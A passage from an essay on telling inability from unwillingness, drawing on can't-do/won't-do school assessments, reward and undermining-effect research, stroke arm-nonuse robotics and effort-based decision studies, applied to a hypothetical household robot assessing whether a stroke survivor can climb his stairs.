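### The can't do/won't do assessment

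Schools have a standard way of using rewards to tell whether a pupil can't do the work or doesn't want to. A teacher faces the same problem as the robot whenever a pupil hands in a nearly empty page of sums. Lloyd (2026), in *Won't vs can't, again...sigh*, explains that the difference matters because a pupil who can't do the work needs teaching, which may take a lot of effort, while one who won't do it needs something else.

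Teachers call the procedure the can't do/won't do assessment. Healey, in *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, sets out its scoring rule on a one-page worksheet from a teacher-training centre in Utah. The assessment goes as follows:

1. The pupil takes a short test with no reward, which gives a baseline score.
2. The teacher sets a goal, which is to beat that score.
3. The teacher offers a reward for reaching the goal.
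4. The pupil takes another test of similar difficulty.
5. The teacher works out the percentage change from the baseline and compares the new score with a cut score, the level expected of pupils at that stage.

A gain of less than 15% indicates a skill problem. A gain of 15% or more indicates a motivation problem if the new score reaches the cut score, and both problems if it does not. In Healey's examples, the baseline is 50 and the cut score is 77.

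| Score with a reward | Change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | Motivation |
| 55 | 10% | Skill |
| 65 | 30% | Both |

Because the pupil earns the reward only by succeeding, this assessment could mistake self-doubt for inability. Setting the goal just above the pupil's last score reduces that danger. A pupil who has just scored 50 can easily imagine scoring 51, while a pupil who must reach 77 may give up before starting. With c = 4 and v = 2, raising p̂ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the reward needed from 38 to 6. The robot could do the same by rewarding the man for getting one step higher than last time.

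The 15% threshold is harder to defend, because scores on short tests vary from one sitting to the next. Suppose a pupil's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points. A pupil with a true level of 50 who is indifferent to the reward would still gain 7.5 points or more about one time in five, and the teacher would conclude that the problem was motivation. A pupil who scored 20 needs to gain only 3 points, which would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Practice on the first test would add to these false alarms. The teacher could reduce them by giving several tests with and without the reward, in mixed order. A pupil who knows the rule could also hold back on the first test to make the goal easier.

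Some schools rule out simpler explanations before they use the assessment. Altar Valley Schools' *Special Education Process Flow Chart* places it after extra teaching for the whole class, and reserves it for pupils who are still struggling and in the bottom 16%. If most of the class cannot do the sums, the teaching is more likely to be the cause, so there is little reason to test one child's motivation. Likewise, the robot should replace the dead light bulb on the landing before it offers a reward.

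### How often the school method is right

In 2004, Duhon and colleagues tested the logic of the assessment with four pupils, offering each an incentive for reaching a set level of performance. *Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions* (Dufrene, Witt and colleagues, 2008) explains that a pupil who reached it probably needed rewards for better work, while one who did not probably needed instruction. Duhon and colleagues then gave every pupil both remedies in alternation, and all four did better with the one the assessment had indicated. This design is good because it checks the assessment's result against what later helped. But choosing between the two remedies at random would be right for all four pupils one time in sixteen.

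Lerman and colleagues, also in 2004, developed a longer procedure for six children with autism. Hafen (2013), in *The Role of Assessment in Identifying Effective Teaching Interventions*, repeated it with eight toddlers aged 16 to 26 months who had no diagnoses. The tasks included sorting objects, fitting puzzle pieces and picking out a named animal from three. The experimenter began with sets of ten trials without a reward. She then rewarded each correct response, usually with a small piece of a food the child had chosen, and added praise and some easy tasks in between. If that was not enough, she stopped the rewards and prompted the child by demonstrating the answer or moving the right object closer. If prompts were not enough either, she combined them with rewards. When a method seemed to work, she withdrew it and then reintroduced it to make sure.

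The procedure found an effective method for 20 of the 23 tasks.

| What was enough | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 3 |
| Prompts alone | 6 |
| Reward and prompts together | 9 |
| Both at first, and then reward alone | 2 |
| No effective method found | 3 |

The assessment gave a simple answer to "can't or won't?" for only nine of these tasks. The most common finding was that the child needed both help and a reason to do the task. In two further cases, the answer changed during the assessment, because a child who needed help at first later did well with a reward alone.

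The figure of 20 out of 23 describes how often the procedure found something that worked, which is easier than diagnosing the cause. Hafen points out that each kind of deficit can look like the other. Rewards may teach a skill quickly. A toddler who gets a biscuit only for touching the bear soon learns which animal is the bear, and then looks as if she had known all along and not cared. Prompts can motivate, because they reduce the effort a task takes. A child who could do the puzzle but found it tedious may finish it once someone holds the piece over the right hole, and then looks as if he had lacked the skill. The reward can raise p and the prompt lowers c, so neither isolates the quantity the experimenter wants to measure.

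The assessment was also slow, taking between 17 and 70 sessions per task. Hafen checked whether the first session of each kind alone would have given the same result. It did for nine of the 20 tasks with a clear answer.

She then compared a quick assessment with two longer ones in three other toddlers. She counted an assessment's result as right if the child later stayed at 80% correct or better with the recommended method and did better with it than with a rejected one.

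| Type of assessment | Average time | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One session of each kind, then a brief check | 27 minutes | 3 of 6 |
| Several sessions of each kind, in mixed order | 55 minutes | 3 of 6 |
| One kind at a time until scores settled, then removal and return | 81 minutes | 6 of 8 |

With so few children, these error rates are very rough. Some of the errors were near misses, with children at 73% or 77% instead of 80%. Still, half of the quick verdicts were wrong, and a robot that relied on a single rewarded climb would be taking a similar shortcut. Seventy doubtful attempts at the stairs would be dangerous for a man recovering from a stroke, unlike seventy rounds of block sorting for a toddler, so the robot would have to repeat its tests on something safer.

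### How far rewards raise test scores

If people often hold back when they have nothing to gain, a robot that measures ability without offering a reward will underestimate them. Psychologists have studied whether rewards raise performance most closely with intelligence tests. Hafen describes an early experiment by Ayllon and Kelly in which 12 people with developmental disabilities took a standard test, then retook it the same day, this time receiving a token for each correct answer. Their scores rose significantly, although practice may partly explain why.

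A 2011 meta-analysis of 46 samples by Duckworth and colleagues found that people who were offered money or gifts scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests than people who were not. This is 9.6 points on the usual scale, enough to move someone with an average score into the top 27%. If the effect were this large for ordinary adults, scores from people with nothing at stake would be a poor guide to what they could do.

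Critics doubt that figure for two main reasons. One is that some of the largest effects in the meta-analysis come from the work of Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to making false statements about his drug research. His conviction did not concern his incentive studies, but few researchers would now rely on them. The other is that only two of the 46 samples consisted of adults, as Gignac (2018) notes in *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort, but not intelligence test performance*.

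Gignac tested 99 university students, who each took two versions of a set of tests in one session. Half had a chance to win money on the first version and half on the second. The students reported trying harder when money was at stake, but their scores did not rise significantly, even on four speed tests where extra effort seems most likely to help. The offer was not very attractive, though. Only students in the top 10% could enter a draw for three chances to win $75, which comes to at most about $2.30 per student. Most students were also unlikely to qualify, and a reward for an unlikely success does the least to motivate someone who doubts himself. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

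Better rewards have had similar results. Gignac describes an experiment by Borghans and colleagues in which 180 adults earned nothing, €0.10, €0.40 or €1 for each correct answer. Higher pay led them to spend more time on the questions, but they did not get more of them right. *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) reports three randomised experiments with about 1,200 adults. None found a significant effect, and the combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points. These adult studies suggest that a healthy volunteer's unrewarded score is usually close to the best they can do. But a child who did not choose to be in the classroom may be able to try much harder than volunteers, who have already agreed to take a test.

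Evidence from schools supports that distinction. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave a short mathematics test to pupils in the United States and Shanghai. Just before it began, some pupils received cash and learned that they would lose part of it for each wrong or missing answer. They had no time to study, so any gain had to come from effort during the test. The American pupils improved substantially, while the pupils in Shanghai, who scored much higher to begin with, did not. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that international rankings partly measure how hard pupils try on a test that does not count. The NEA News article *If Rewards Improve Test Scores, What's Really Being Tested?* (2016) raises a similar doubt about standardised tests, citing a Chicago trial in which researchers offered pupils $90 for doing well.

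The Shanghai pupils had plenty of skill but gained little, probably because they were already trying hard. The school rule would wrongly treat their small gain as a sign of missing skill. A reward that changes nothing shows only that it didn't produce useful extra effort. The person may already have been giving full effort, or may have ignored the offer. The man who never goes near the stairs can't already be giving full effort to climbing them, but he might be if the robot were timing how fast he buttons his shirt.

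### When more effort does not help

A reward may make someone try harder without changing their chance of success, depending on what the task requires. *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?* (Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues, 2025) compared finding a rule with applying one. Participants saw eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour and were divided into two groups of four by a hidden rule. In the easiest version, large shapes belonged to one group and small shapes to the other. Participants guessed the group for each card, saw whether they were right, and then took a test on all eight.

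In the first of these experiments, 418 people could win a $10 bonus. A perfect score gave them a 6%, 50% or 100% chance of winning it, depending on the condition. People with more to gain did no better on the test. Osborn Popp and colleagues also tried longer training, certain payments instead of lottery chances, and large and small prizes for the same person. In the fifth experiment, which had 318 participants and a plan registered in advance, correct answers were worth over 60 times as much in some rounds as in others, but performance still did not clearly improve. For the harder rules, however, the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" only weakly, by factors of 1.6 and 3.

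The results do not show whether these people tried harder before failing. Response times did not clearly rise in any of the five experiments, so the participants may have put in no more effort, or may have done so in a way that timing does not capture. The sixth experiment is a better example of more effort with little gain. In it, 200 people could read the rule on the screen and had to judge which group had more cards in a display of 24. When more points were at stake, they took much longer and became slightly more accurate. Gignac's students and Borghans's volunteers are clearer cases of more effort with no measurable gain.

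The man on the stairs may also not know the best way to climb them. People with one weak leg usually find it easier to go up with the strong leg first, and a man who keeps leading with the weak one may fail however much the robot offers him. The robot would record a failure after a real attempt and might order a stair lift, when a minute's instruction would have been enough. So when he fails despite the offer of a reward, the robot should look at how he failed and teach him anything obvious before it permanently lowers its estimate of p. It should also not raise the reward after every failure, because if the first offer already produced his full effort, a bigger one will only make the next failure more disappointing.

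### Losing interest once the rewards stop

Rewards can also reduce a person's desire to do the task, which is what the robot is testing for. Psychologists call this the undermining effect. *People's naiveté about how extrinsic rewards influence intrinsic motivation* (Murayama, Kitagami and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical experiment from 2010. People played a mildly enjoyable game, and some earned money for doing well. The experimenter then said the study was over and briefly left each person alone with the game and other things to do. Those who had earned money chose to play less often than those who had not.

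Most people do not expect this. Murayama and colleagues described the experiment to 259 Japanese students and 130 American adults and asked them to predict the result. Only 25.5% of the students and 13.8% of the adults predicted it correctly. Over half of each group (56.4% and 68.5%) thought the paid players would play more, and they were more confident on average than those who were correct. A family that urges the robot to reward the man may therefore be quite sure that a reward will do him good. A robot that has learned about motivation from what people commonly say may be equally confident.

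Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that rewards people expected reduced how much they later chose to do the activity. The average effect was −0.40 standard deviations when people earned the reward just for taking part, −0.36 when they had to finish the task, and −0.28 when they had to do it well. Rewarding an attempt is the best way for the robot to avoid mistaking self-doubt for inability, but this kind of reward also had the largest estimated loss of interest. Surprise rewards did not have this effect, but they cannot persuade anyone to try. Praise and other positive feedback increased later interest by 0.33 standard deviations.

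Cameron, Banko and Pierce disputed this conclusion in 2001, arguing that pooling all kinds of task had hidden a difference between dull and enjoyable ones. In their meta-analysis, rewards increased later engagement with dull tasks. Rewards did harm mainly when people already enjoyed the task and expected a tangible reward that had little to do with how well they did. When the reward depended closely on performance, they found no harm and sometimes a benefit. The two groups still disagree about rewards for doing well, and the 2010 experiment, which used such a reward, supports Deci and colleagues. They largely agree that paying people just for taking part in something enjoyable does harm.

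Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed and often weak. Nevada Policy's *Student Incentives* (2024) cites Harvard research in which pupils kept up their new habits after the payments ended and may have become more interested in learning, but this account is second-hand and the group advocates paying pupils. The families in Bangladesh who kept migrating after the subsidy ended are a better example, although the work itself paid well.

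Even a small loss of interest could cancel out what the man gains from a successful climb. Suppose that p̂ = 0.8, v = 4.5 and c = 4. His p̂v is 3.6, so he stays downstairs, but a reward of 0.5 for trying is enough to make him climb. He reaches the top, and p̂ rises to 0.95. If his interest has not changed, p̂v is 4.275 and he will go up again without a reward. But if the reward has made the workshop feel like a chore and lowered v to 4, p̂v is only 3.8 and he stays downstairs. The robot would see him climb for a reward and stop when the reward ended, and would probably conclude that he had never cared about the workshop.

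The dispute between the two groups suggests a way to lower this risk. He enjoys woodwork and probably finds the stairs dull, so the robot should reward the climb, not the woodwork. It should tell him beforehand that it will offer the reward only once or twice, and afterwards tell him accurately how well he climbed. Nobody seems to have tested this with a robot, and the climb and an afternoon in the workshop may be too closely tied for him to separate them.

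### Pressure and dangerous attempts

The formulas measure r by what the reward is worth to the man, and the same sum is worth more to someone who is short of money. Suppose the pain of a climb is equivalent to a loss of 12, and p̂v is close to zero. An offer of £50 might be worth 3 to a man with a good pension, who would refuse it, and 15 to a man behind with his heating bill, who would accept. A robot that relied on money would therefore tend to test poor people more often and on harder tasks. The poorer man would bear all the pain of a test meant to inform the robot's decision, and the robot could often get the same information less painfully. One can argue that he is still better off for having the choice, because without the offer he would avoid the pain but go without heating.

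A more serious problem is that the robot may control things the man already needs. Hafen's experimenters kept the toddlers' chosen treats out of the classroom between sessions, with a few exceptions. This keeps a reward attractive, and restricting access to a biscuit does little harm. A household robot could make a reward very effective in the same way, for instance by bringing the man's supper or calling his daughter only after he had tried the stairs. But the offer would then be a threat, because refusing it would leave him worse off than if the robot had never made it. A reward should be something extra, so that he loses nothing he normally has by turning it down.

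The most immediate danger is that someone who really cannot do the task will try it for the reward. In the example of 100 men, paying for trying led all fifty who could not climb the stairs to attempt them, and 45 failed. Offering 10 for success led none of those fifty to try, because they all knew their limits. Paying for success is safer for people who judge their ability accurately, though it misses people who underestimate what they can do. It does not protect a man who overestimates himself. With p = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.8, he tries for any prize above 3 and falls nine times out of ten.

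A fall that breaks his hip could harm him far more than reaching the workshop would benefit him. If the harm from a failed climb is 50, the expected harm is 10 for a man with p = 0.8 and 45 for a man with p = 0.1. With the earlier payoffs, even knowing his case for certain would raise the robot's expected payoff by only 4, so the robot should never reward an unprotected climb, however confident he seems. It can safely reward an attempt at buttoning a shirt or making a sandwich, where the worst result is some frustration. On the stairs, it can reward him for putting his weight on the first step while it stands behind him, ready to catch him.

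## Testing the skill directly

The robot could skip the rewards and ask the man to climb, with a harness to catch him if he stumbles. The robot would learn more about his ability this way than from any other single test. But he may act differently when a robot asks him, holds him and watches him than he does on an ordinary day.

Health workers have standard terms for this difference, capacity and performance, which come from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF). WHO's introduction to the classification, *The ICF* (2024), defines capacity as what a person can do in a standardised environment, often during a clinical assessment, and performance as what the person actually does in their usual environment. If the man climbed a flight of stairs in the hospital gym last week, he has the capacity to climb one, even though his performance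 at home is still no flights in ninety days.

WHO treats the gap between capacity and performance as a guide to what to change in the person's surroundings. That makes sense if the gym has two handrails and good light and the stairs at home have neither. But the same gap could come from an outdated belief, a lack of interest or a habit, and a second handrail would not fix any of these. Capacity also differs slightly from p, which is defined for his own stairs and no help. The classification has optional codes for capacity with assistance and performance without it, and a household robot should likewise record how much it helped whenever it records a success.

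### A robot that tests reaching

Some people who have had a stroke keep using their stronger arm for nearly everything, even after the weaker one has recovered. *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that measures this nonuse. The person sits at a table in a shoulder harness, which stops them from leaning forward instead of reaching, and rests both index fingers on a small box. A robot arm holds a button 10 to 30 cm from the box and up to 40 cm above the table. After a random pause of up to two seconds, the button lights up, a second robot with a face gives the cue, and the person has 3.1 seconds to press the button.

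The test has two phases of about 20 minutes, each with 100 targets spread evenly through the space:

1. The person may use either hand, and should press the button as quickly and accurately as possible.
2. The person must use the arm that the stroke affected.

Comparing the phases shows whether the person avoids an arm that works. Here is a simplified version for three targets on the affected side.

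| Presses it when required to use the affected arm | Chooses that arm when free | Gap (percentage points) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 60 | Nonuse |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | Inability |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | The arm works and the person uses it |

The gap is small in both of the last two rows, so a tester needs the two percentages as well as the difference between them.

The actual score is more complicated because healthy people do not use both arms equally either. Ten right-handed people who had not had a stroke used their right hand in 60% of the space and their left in the other 40%. Someone who uses the right arm for only 30% of reaches to a point on the far left may be behaving normally. Dennler and colleagues therefore account for how often the healthy group chose that arm for each point and how quickly they reached it. They estimate these quantities across the space,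 subtract a measure of free use from the chance of success under instruction, and combine the differences. The results ranged from 0.849 to 1.71, so the score can be used to rank people but is not a percentage.

Fourteen stroke survivors took the test, and 12 attended all three sessions. Among the 13 who also had results from an established clinical test of nonuse, the correlation between the two measures was 0.693. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.23 to 0.90. The average of three sessions had a reliability of 0.908, which by the usual conversion implies about 0.77 for a single session.

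Scores correlated less well between the first and second sessions (0.662) than between the second and third (0.948). Dennler and colleagues recommend a short practice session before the sessions that count. A household robot should likewise be cautious about the result the first time it asks someone to do anything in a harness.

The researchers admitted only people who could reach at least 30 cm forward and 30 cm up without pain or help. Their results therefore show that the test can rank people who all have some use of the arm, but give little evidence of whether it can identify someone in the "inability" row of the table. The test also covers only reaching, not the finger movements needed to hold a chisel or do up a button. Everyone in the study had been right-handed before the stroke.

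A direct test gives more detail than a yes or no. One person whose right arm was affected used it for 37% of the targets overall, but mostly avoided it for high targets on the right and kept using it for low ones. A therapist could then have the person practise high reaches. Similarly, a robot on the stairs would learn more from finding that the man manages eight steps and stops at the turn than from recording only a failure.

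The reaching test also rules out a lack of interest in the button as the reason someone favours the left hand, because everyone is trying to press it and only the choice of arm varies. A man who stays downstairs, by contrast, may not want what is upstairs. To copy the design, the robot would have to watch him choose between two ways of getting somewhere he is already going. For example, once he has accepted an assisted trip to the workshop, the robot could let him decide at the bottom step whether to ride or walk. If he always rides but can walk when asked, he has the same kind of gap as the person in the first row.

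### Hidden tests and short time limits

Dennler and colleagues used the Actual Amount of Use Test as their clinical comparison. An experimenter leads the patient through 14 everyday tasks, such as pulling out a chair and leafing through a book, while secretly filming them. The experimenter then reveals the test and repeats the tasks, encouraging the patient to use the affected arm as much as possible. A therapist watches the video and notes whether the patient tried to use that arm in each task. Someone who used it in 4 tasks unprompted and 12 with encouragement would score (12 − 4)/14, or 0.57.

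Secrecy matters because patients know what their therapist hopes to see. A patient who wants to please may reach for every cup with the weak arm, then go back to using the strong one after the session. Another may hide the weak arm because it shakes. *New Robotic System Assesses Mobility After Stroke* (Dawson, 2023) calls this the "observer's paradox". The man with the workshop might climb while a robot watches because he thinks a good patient would, or refuse because he hates being watched.

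But a covert test works only once, because the patient then knows about it. It could not track someone's recovery from month to month, even if it were acceptable for a household robot to test people secretly. Its tasks, which include putting a Polaroid in an album and opening a newspaper, are also dated, and this could make a patient suspicious or just clumsy.

Therapists can ask patients instead. The Motor Activity Log is an interview about 30 activities, such as opening a drawer and putting on socks. *Kinematic measures of Arm-trunk movements during unilateral and bilateral reaching* describes a score of 0 on its scale as "never or incapability to use the affected arm". The lowest score therefore covers both a patient who cannot use the arm and one who can but never does, so it does not make the distinction the robot needs.

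A time limit can also reveal something about a person's ordinary behaviour, even when they know they are being tested. The idea is that people in a hurry use the arm they normally would because they don't have time to work out which one they ought to use. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task* with 22 stroke survivors and an earlier version of the reaching test, which projected targets onto a table. Each person made 70 reaches at each of three speeds and could use either arm.

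| Time allowed once the hand moved | Targets captured with the affected arm | Correlation with the covert test | Reliability across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30.7 | 0.363 (not significant) | 0.691 |
| 0.85 to 1.08 seconds | 27.5 | 0.538 | 0.815 |
| 0.35 to 0.58 seconds | 18.9 | 0.829 | 0.960 |

The shortest time limit brought the open test much closer to the covert one, but there are other explanations for part of this. A short limit makes the task harder as well as more hurried, so it makes sense to use the better arm. Kim and colleagues also counted only reaches that captured the target in time, so some of the drop from 30.7 to 18.9 could come from people who chose the weak arm but arrived late, rather than from people who avoided it. They compared this count with the covert test's rating of how well people moved, and a weaker arm would lower both. The fastest round always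 came last, so tiredness may also have contributed.

Dennler and colleagues' limit of 3.1 seconds is much longer, although their timing starts at the cue rather than when the hand moves. They chose it partly to keep each phase to about 20 minutes, and every healthy participant could reach every target in that time. This limit probably adds less difficulty than a half-second limit, but it leaves more time to think about which arm to use.

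A time limit would be a bad idea on the stairs, where hurrying could cause a fall. The robot could still look for moments when the man acts without thinking much, such as when the telephone rings on the landing. If he starts up the stairs before remembering that he doesn't climb them, the robot gets some evidence about whether he is physically able to. It would need to be close enough to catch him.

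### When he can and wants to but does something else

Habit may explain why someone doesn't do a thing they can do, though people often assume the person is unwilling. In *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke*, Sporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reach with the stronger arm out of habit.

Thirty stroke survivors sat with both arms supported by a robotic frame. Two targets appeared, one 2 cm in front of each hand, and each hand could reach only its own target. A target marked X was worth 20 points and one marked O was worth 10. Participants tried to earn as many points as they could, first with unlimited time and then under pressure to decide quickly. To keep up the pressure, the researchers made some of the hurried trials fail no matter how fast the person moved.

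When the affected arm offered more points and there was no hurry, people used the stronger arm in only about 2% of trials. They could evidently use the affected arm, and they wanted the points enough to do it. Under time pressure, they used the stronger arm in about 22% of these trials, and lost 10 points each time. If hurrying had only made them careless, they would also have made more mistakes when the stronger arm was the better choice, but those mistakes did not increase significantly.

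Sporn and colleagues checked whether people had switched arms for a good reason. The stronger arm was not significantly faster in the hurried trials, and people did not favour it after a failed one. The change in arm use also did not depend on which hand had been dominant before the stroke. The experiment had no comparison group without a stroke, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the stroke. Even under pressure, people chose the affected arm, which was more rewarding, in nearly four out of five trials.

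The rule that the man tries when p̂v > c assumes that he considers the climb, so it does not cover habit. Suppose p̂ = 0.9, v = 20 and c = 3. His p̂v is 18, so by this rule he should be in the workshop every afternoon. But during his first weeks at home, when he could not climb, he got used to sitting in the armchair after lunch, and he still goes there without thinking about it. He would pass a skill test and gladly accept an assisted trip. A robot that treated his ordinary afternoons as a choice would wrongly conclude that he preferred the chair.

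Some participants said they favoured their stronger arm when "life gets busy". Sporn and colleagues suggest tying the neglected action to a cue, with a plan such as "If I reach for a cup, I will use my paretic arm" (the one weakened by the stroke). They did not test such plans in this experiment. For the man, a similar plan might be to walk to the stairs when he puts down his lunch plate. This would cost far less than a stair lift, and if it works, the robot will also learn that neither his legs nor his interest in woodwork was the problem.

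### Setting the effort before varying the reward

A flight of stairs can be easy for one person and close to the limit for another, so if both refuse to climb it for a small reward, their refusals mean different things. Researchers who study apathy, a loss of motivation that often accompanies brain disease, account for this by first measuring each person's maximum and then setting the difficulty of every task as a fraction of it.

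In *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018) had 39 people with Parkinson's disease, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people of similar age squeeze a hand grip that measures force. Each person squeezed as hard as possible three times with each hand, and the strongest squeeze counted as that hand's maximum. They then saw a series of cartoon apple trees. Each tree had 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 apples, worth a penny each, and showed the force needed to earn them, which was one of six levels from 10% to 80% of the person's maximum. Everyone saw each of the 36 combinations of reward and effort five times, for a total of 180 offers.

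People who accepted an offer had to hold the squeeze for a second, and people who refused had to wait just as long, so refusing did not end the session sooner. To limit fatigue, the researchers switched randomly between hands, let people rest between blocks, and waived the squeeze for a quarter of accepted offers, although participants had to decide as if they would always have to squeeze. Choices did not shift systematically from the first block to the last.

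Participants managed the required force on more than 95% of the offers they accepted, and apathetic patients did not differ from the others. So the apathetic patients could do what they agreed to do. But their acceptance rate was 10 percentage points lower than the other patients' and 15 points lower than the healthy group's. Most of the difference came from small rewards, particularly when the squeeze was easy. When the reward was large, with plenty of apples on offer, apathetic patients worked as hard as anyone. Le Heron and colleagues conclude that apathetic patients were less motivated by rewards but no more deterred by effort.

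All the patients did the task twice, once on their usual medication and once after going without it overnight. They accepted about 6 percentage points more offers on the medication, while their maximum grip was almost the same. Willingness can therefore change within a day when strength does not. Before comparing two tests, a robot should note when its user last took his tablets.

The total number of refusals would not have been enough to reach these conclusions. Two people might each refuse 40% of the offers, one because a few pence seem worthless and the other because hard squeezes hurt. Varying reward and effort separately tells them apart. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025) ran a shorter version with 125 people, four rewards and four levels of effort, and fitted each person's choices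 to a model of this form:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × reward − e × effort)))

Here a is a general readiness to say yes, b is how strongly rewards attract the person, and e is how strongly effort deters them. People with both Parkinson's disease and depression had a lower b than each of the other groups, including people with depression alone. The groups did not differ significantly in e. In the terms used for the stairs, b is the person's response to value and e is their response to cost.

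Setting the effort to each person's maximum does not fully remove the effect of ability. In this study, people succeeded less often at the harder levels they had agreed to try, and people who succeeded more often also accepted more often. Some people may therefore have refused because they doubted they could succeed (a low p̂), not because they didn't want the money. The finding about rewards held when Costello and colleagues included success rates in their statistical models.

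The method also depends on the person squeezing as hard as they can during calibration. If they squeeze at half strength, whether from fear, tiredness or a wish to seem weak, a task labelled 80% needs only 40% of their real strength. Even with full effort, a single measurement can be unreliable. *Dynamometry for the measurement of grip, pinch, and trunk muscles strength* reports agreement between examiners who tested people soon after a stroke. For grip strength in the affected hand, agreement was 0.95 with one trial, but for a fingertip pinch it was 0.70 with one trial and 0.94 with the average of three.

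Results on apathy itself are less consistent. In *Dysfunctional effort-based decision-making underlies apathy in genetic cerebral small vessel disease*, apathetic patients with an inherited brain disease again refused more of the small rewards than the other patients but matched them when rewards were high. But *Role of serotonin in modulation of decision-making in Parkinson's disease* found no relation between apathy scores and the number of offers people accepted. These studies also compare groups. In Le Heron and colleagues' study, the correlation between patients' acceptance rates and how readily they start everyday activities was only 0.37, far too weak to diagnose one person from their refusals.

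A household robot can use the same design without making a diagnosis. Suppose it knows the highest shelf the man can reach from a low step while holding the rail. It could leave a biscuit tin and a half-finished carving side by side on a shelf well below that one. If he steps up for the biscuits on most days and never for the carving, neither the step nor his balance explains the difference. The robot then has some evidence that he has lost interest in the carving, though he may just want food more often than he wants to carve.

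### How little a few failures prove

Suppose he tries the stairs three times in the harness and fails each time. It is tempting to conclude that he can't climb them. But a man whose true chance of success is 63% would fail three times in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, three failures rule out only chances higher than that. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is

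1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest chance of success not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

These figures are limits rather than best guesses. If the robot initially considered every value of p equally likely, its average estimate would be 20% after three failures and 8% after ten. It should plan around the estimate but also consider the limit before doing anything hard to reverse, such as having the stair lift fitted.

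A single failure in the earlier skill test seemed much more informative, lowering the probability that the man could climb the stairs from 50% to 10%. That drop depended on the assumption that every man passes the test either 90% or 5% of the time. Under the same assumption, three failures would lower the probability to about 0.1%. Yet a man who gets up the stairs half the time fails three times in a row one time in eight, and the robot's model leaves out that possibility. A robot with a simple capability model can therefore become far too certain after only a few tests.

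The table also assumes that he tries his best every time. Suppose instead that he has only a 50% chance of really trying on each attempt, and always fails when he doesn't. Three failures then rule out nothing, because even a man who always succeeds when he tries would fail all three one time in eight. Ten failures would leave his chance of success when he tries anywhere up to 52%. This is another reason to measure how hard he tries.

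The same calculation applies to successes. Three successful climbs in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that his chance of success is at least 37%. This shows that he can sometimes climb, but it is far from enough to justify letting him climb alone. To rule out a failure rate above 1% by counting, the robot would need to see 299 climbs without a failure.

No one is going to do that, so the robot needs to learn more from each climb than whether he reached the top. It can record how far he got, how long each step took and how much weight the harness carried. Suppose the three failed attempts ended at the fourth, seventh and eleventh steps of a flight of thirteen. The formula counts them as three identical failures and treats his chance of success as constant. A therapist would see that he is improving fast and would have him try again. If all three attempts ended at the fourth step, with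 the harness carrying half his weight, the therapist would be much less hopeful.

### From the test to an ordinary afternoon

A complete session of Dennler and colleagues' test involves up to 200 reaches, and the affected arm does the most work in the second phase, when it may already be tired. Fatigue would make the arm look less able than it is, so the test would underestimate nonuse. If the phases were swapped, people who had just spent 20 minutes using the weak arm on instruction might keep using it when free to choose. Kim and colleagues put free choice first at each speed for this reason. Repeated sessions partly undo this precaution, because the free phase of the second session comes after the instructed phase of the first.

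Practice on the test can also affect daily life. One participant in the reaching study later found themselves thinking about the button while working out how to turn their hand to open a cabinet. This may be good for the patient, but later scores then come from someone the earlier tests have already influenced. To find out what the man on the stairs could do before testing began, the robot should give most weight to its early tests, even though he is least used to the harness then.

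Anxiety can lower a score without any change in strength. All 12 people whom Dennler and colleagues interviewed considered the robot safe, but three had worried when the arm came close. Another liked being tested by a machine because there was "no judgement". Nobody compared the robot with a human tester, so we can't tell whether people generally perform better for one than the other. A man who has fallen on these stairs before has more to be anxious about than someone pressing a button at a table, and if his first attempt is cautious, the earlier fall may explain it better than weakness in his legs.

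The physical risk is also greater. The robot arm moved outside its permitted space once in over 8,000 reaches, or about once in forty sessions at 200 reaches a session, and a specialist who attended every session quickly corrected it. The man would have no specialist with him at home. Before testing a whole flight, the robot could test less risky parts of the skill, such as standing up from a chair or stepping onto a low block beside a rail. Passing these tests would not prove that he can climb, because climbing stairs also takes balance and stamina, but a clear failure could spare him a dangerous attempt.

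Finally, the test result has to hold at home. Dennler and colleagues checked their score against the covert test, not against a record of how people used their arms at home. The household robot can test the man on his own stairs, with his usual slippers, lighting and handrail, but it cannot easily test what he does when nobody has asked him to climb. So after he passes, it should stop prompting him and go back to watching for a few weeks. If he still stays downstairs, his log will look the same as before, but the test will have shown that he is strong enough to climb, so the robot can look for the reason in his habits, his confidence or his interest in the workshop.

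## When people hide ability, and when probing changes what they want

A man who can climb the stairs may have a good reason to fail a test of climbing. Suppose the robot also does his laundry, cooks his supper and walks with him to the shops, and an insurer pays for all this because of his stroke. If he climbs a flight of stairs in front of the robot, the insurer might decide that he needs less help. Showing that he can climb would also bring him something, such as a practice programme and afternoons in his workshop. Call that gain g, the worth of the help he could lose H, and the chance of losing it q. He shows what he can do when

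g > qH

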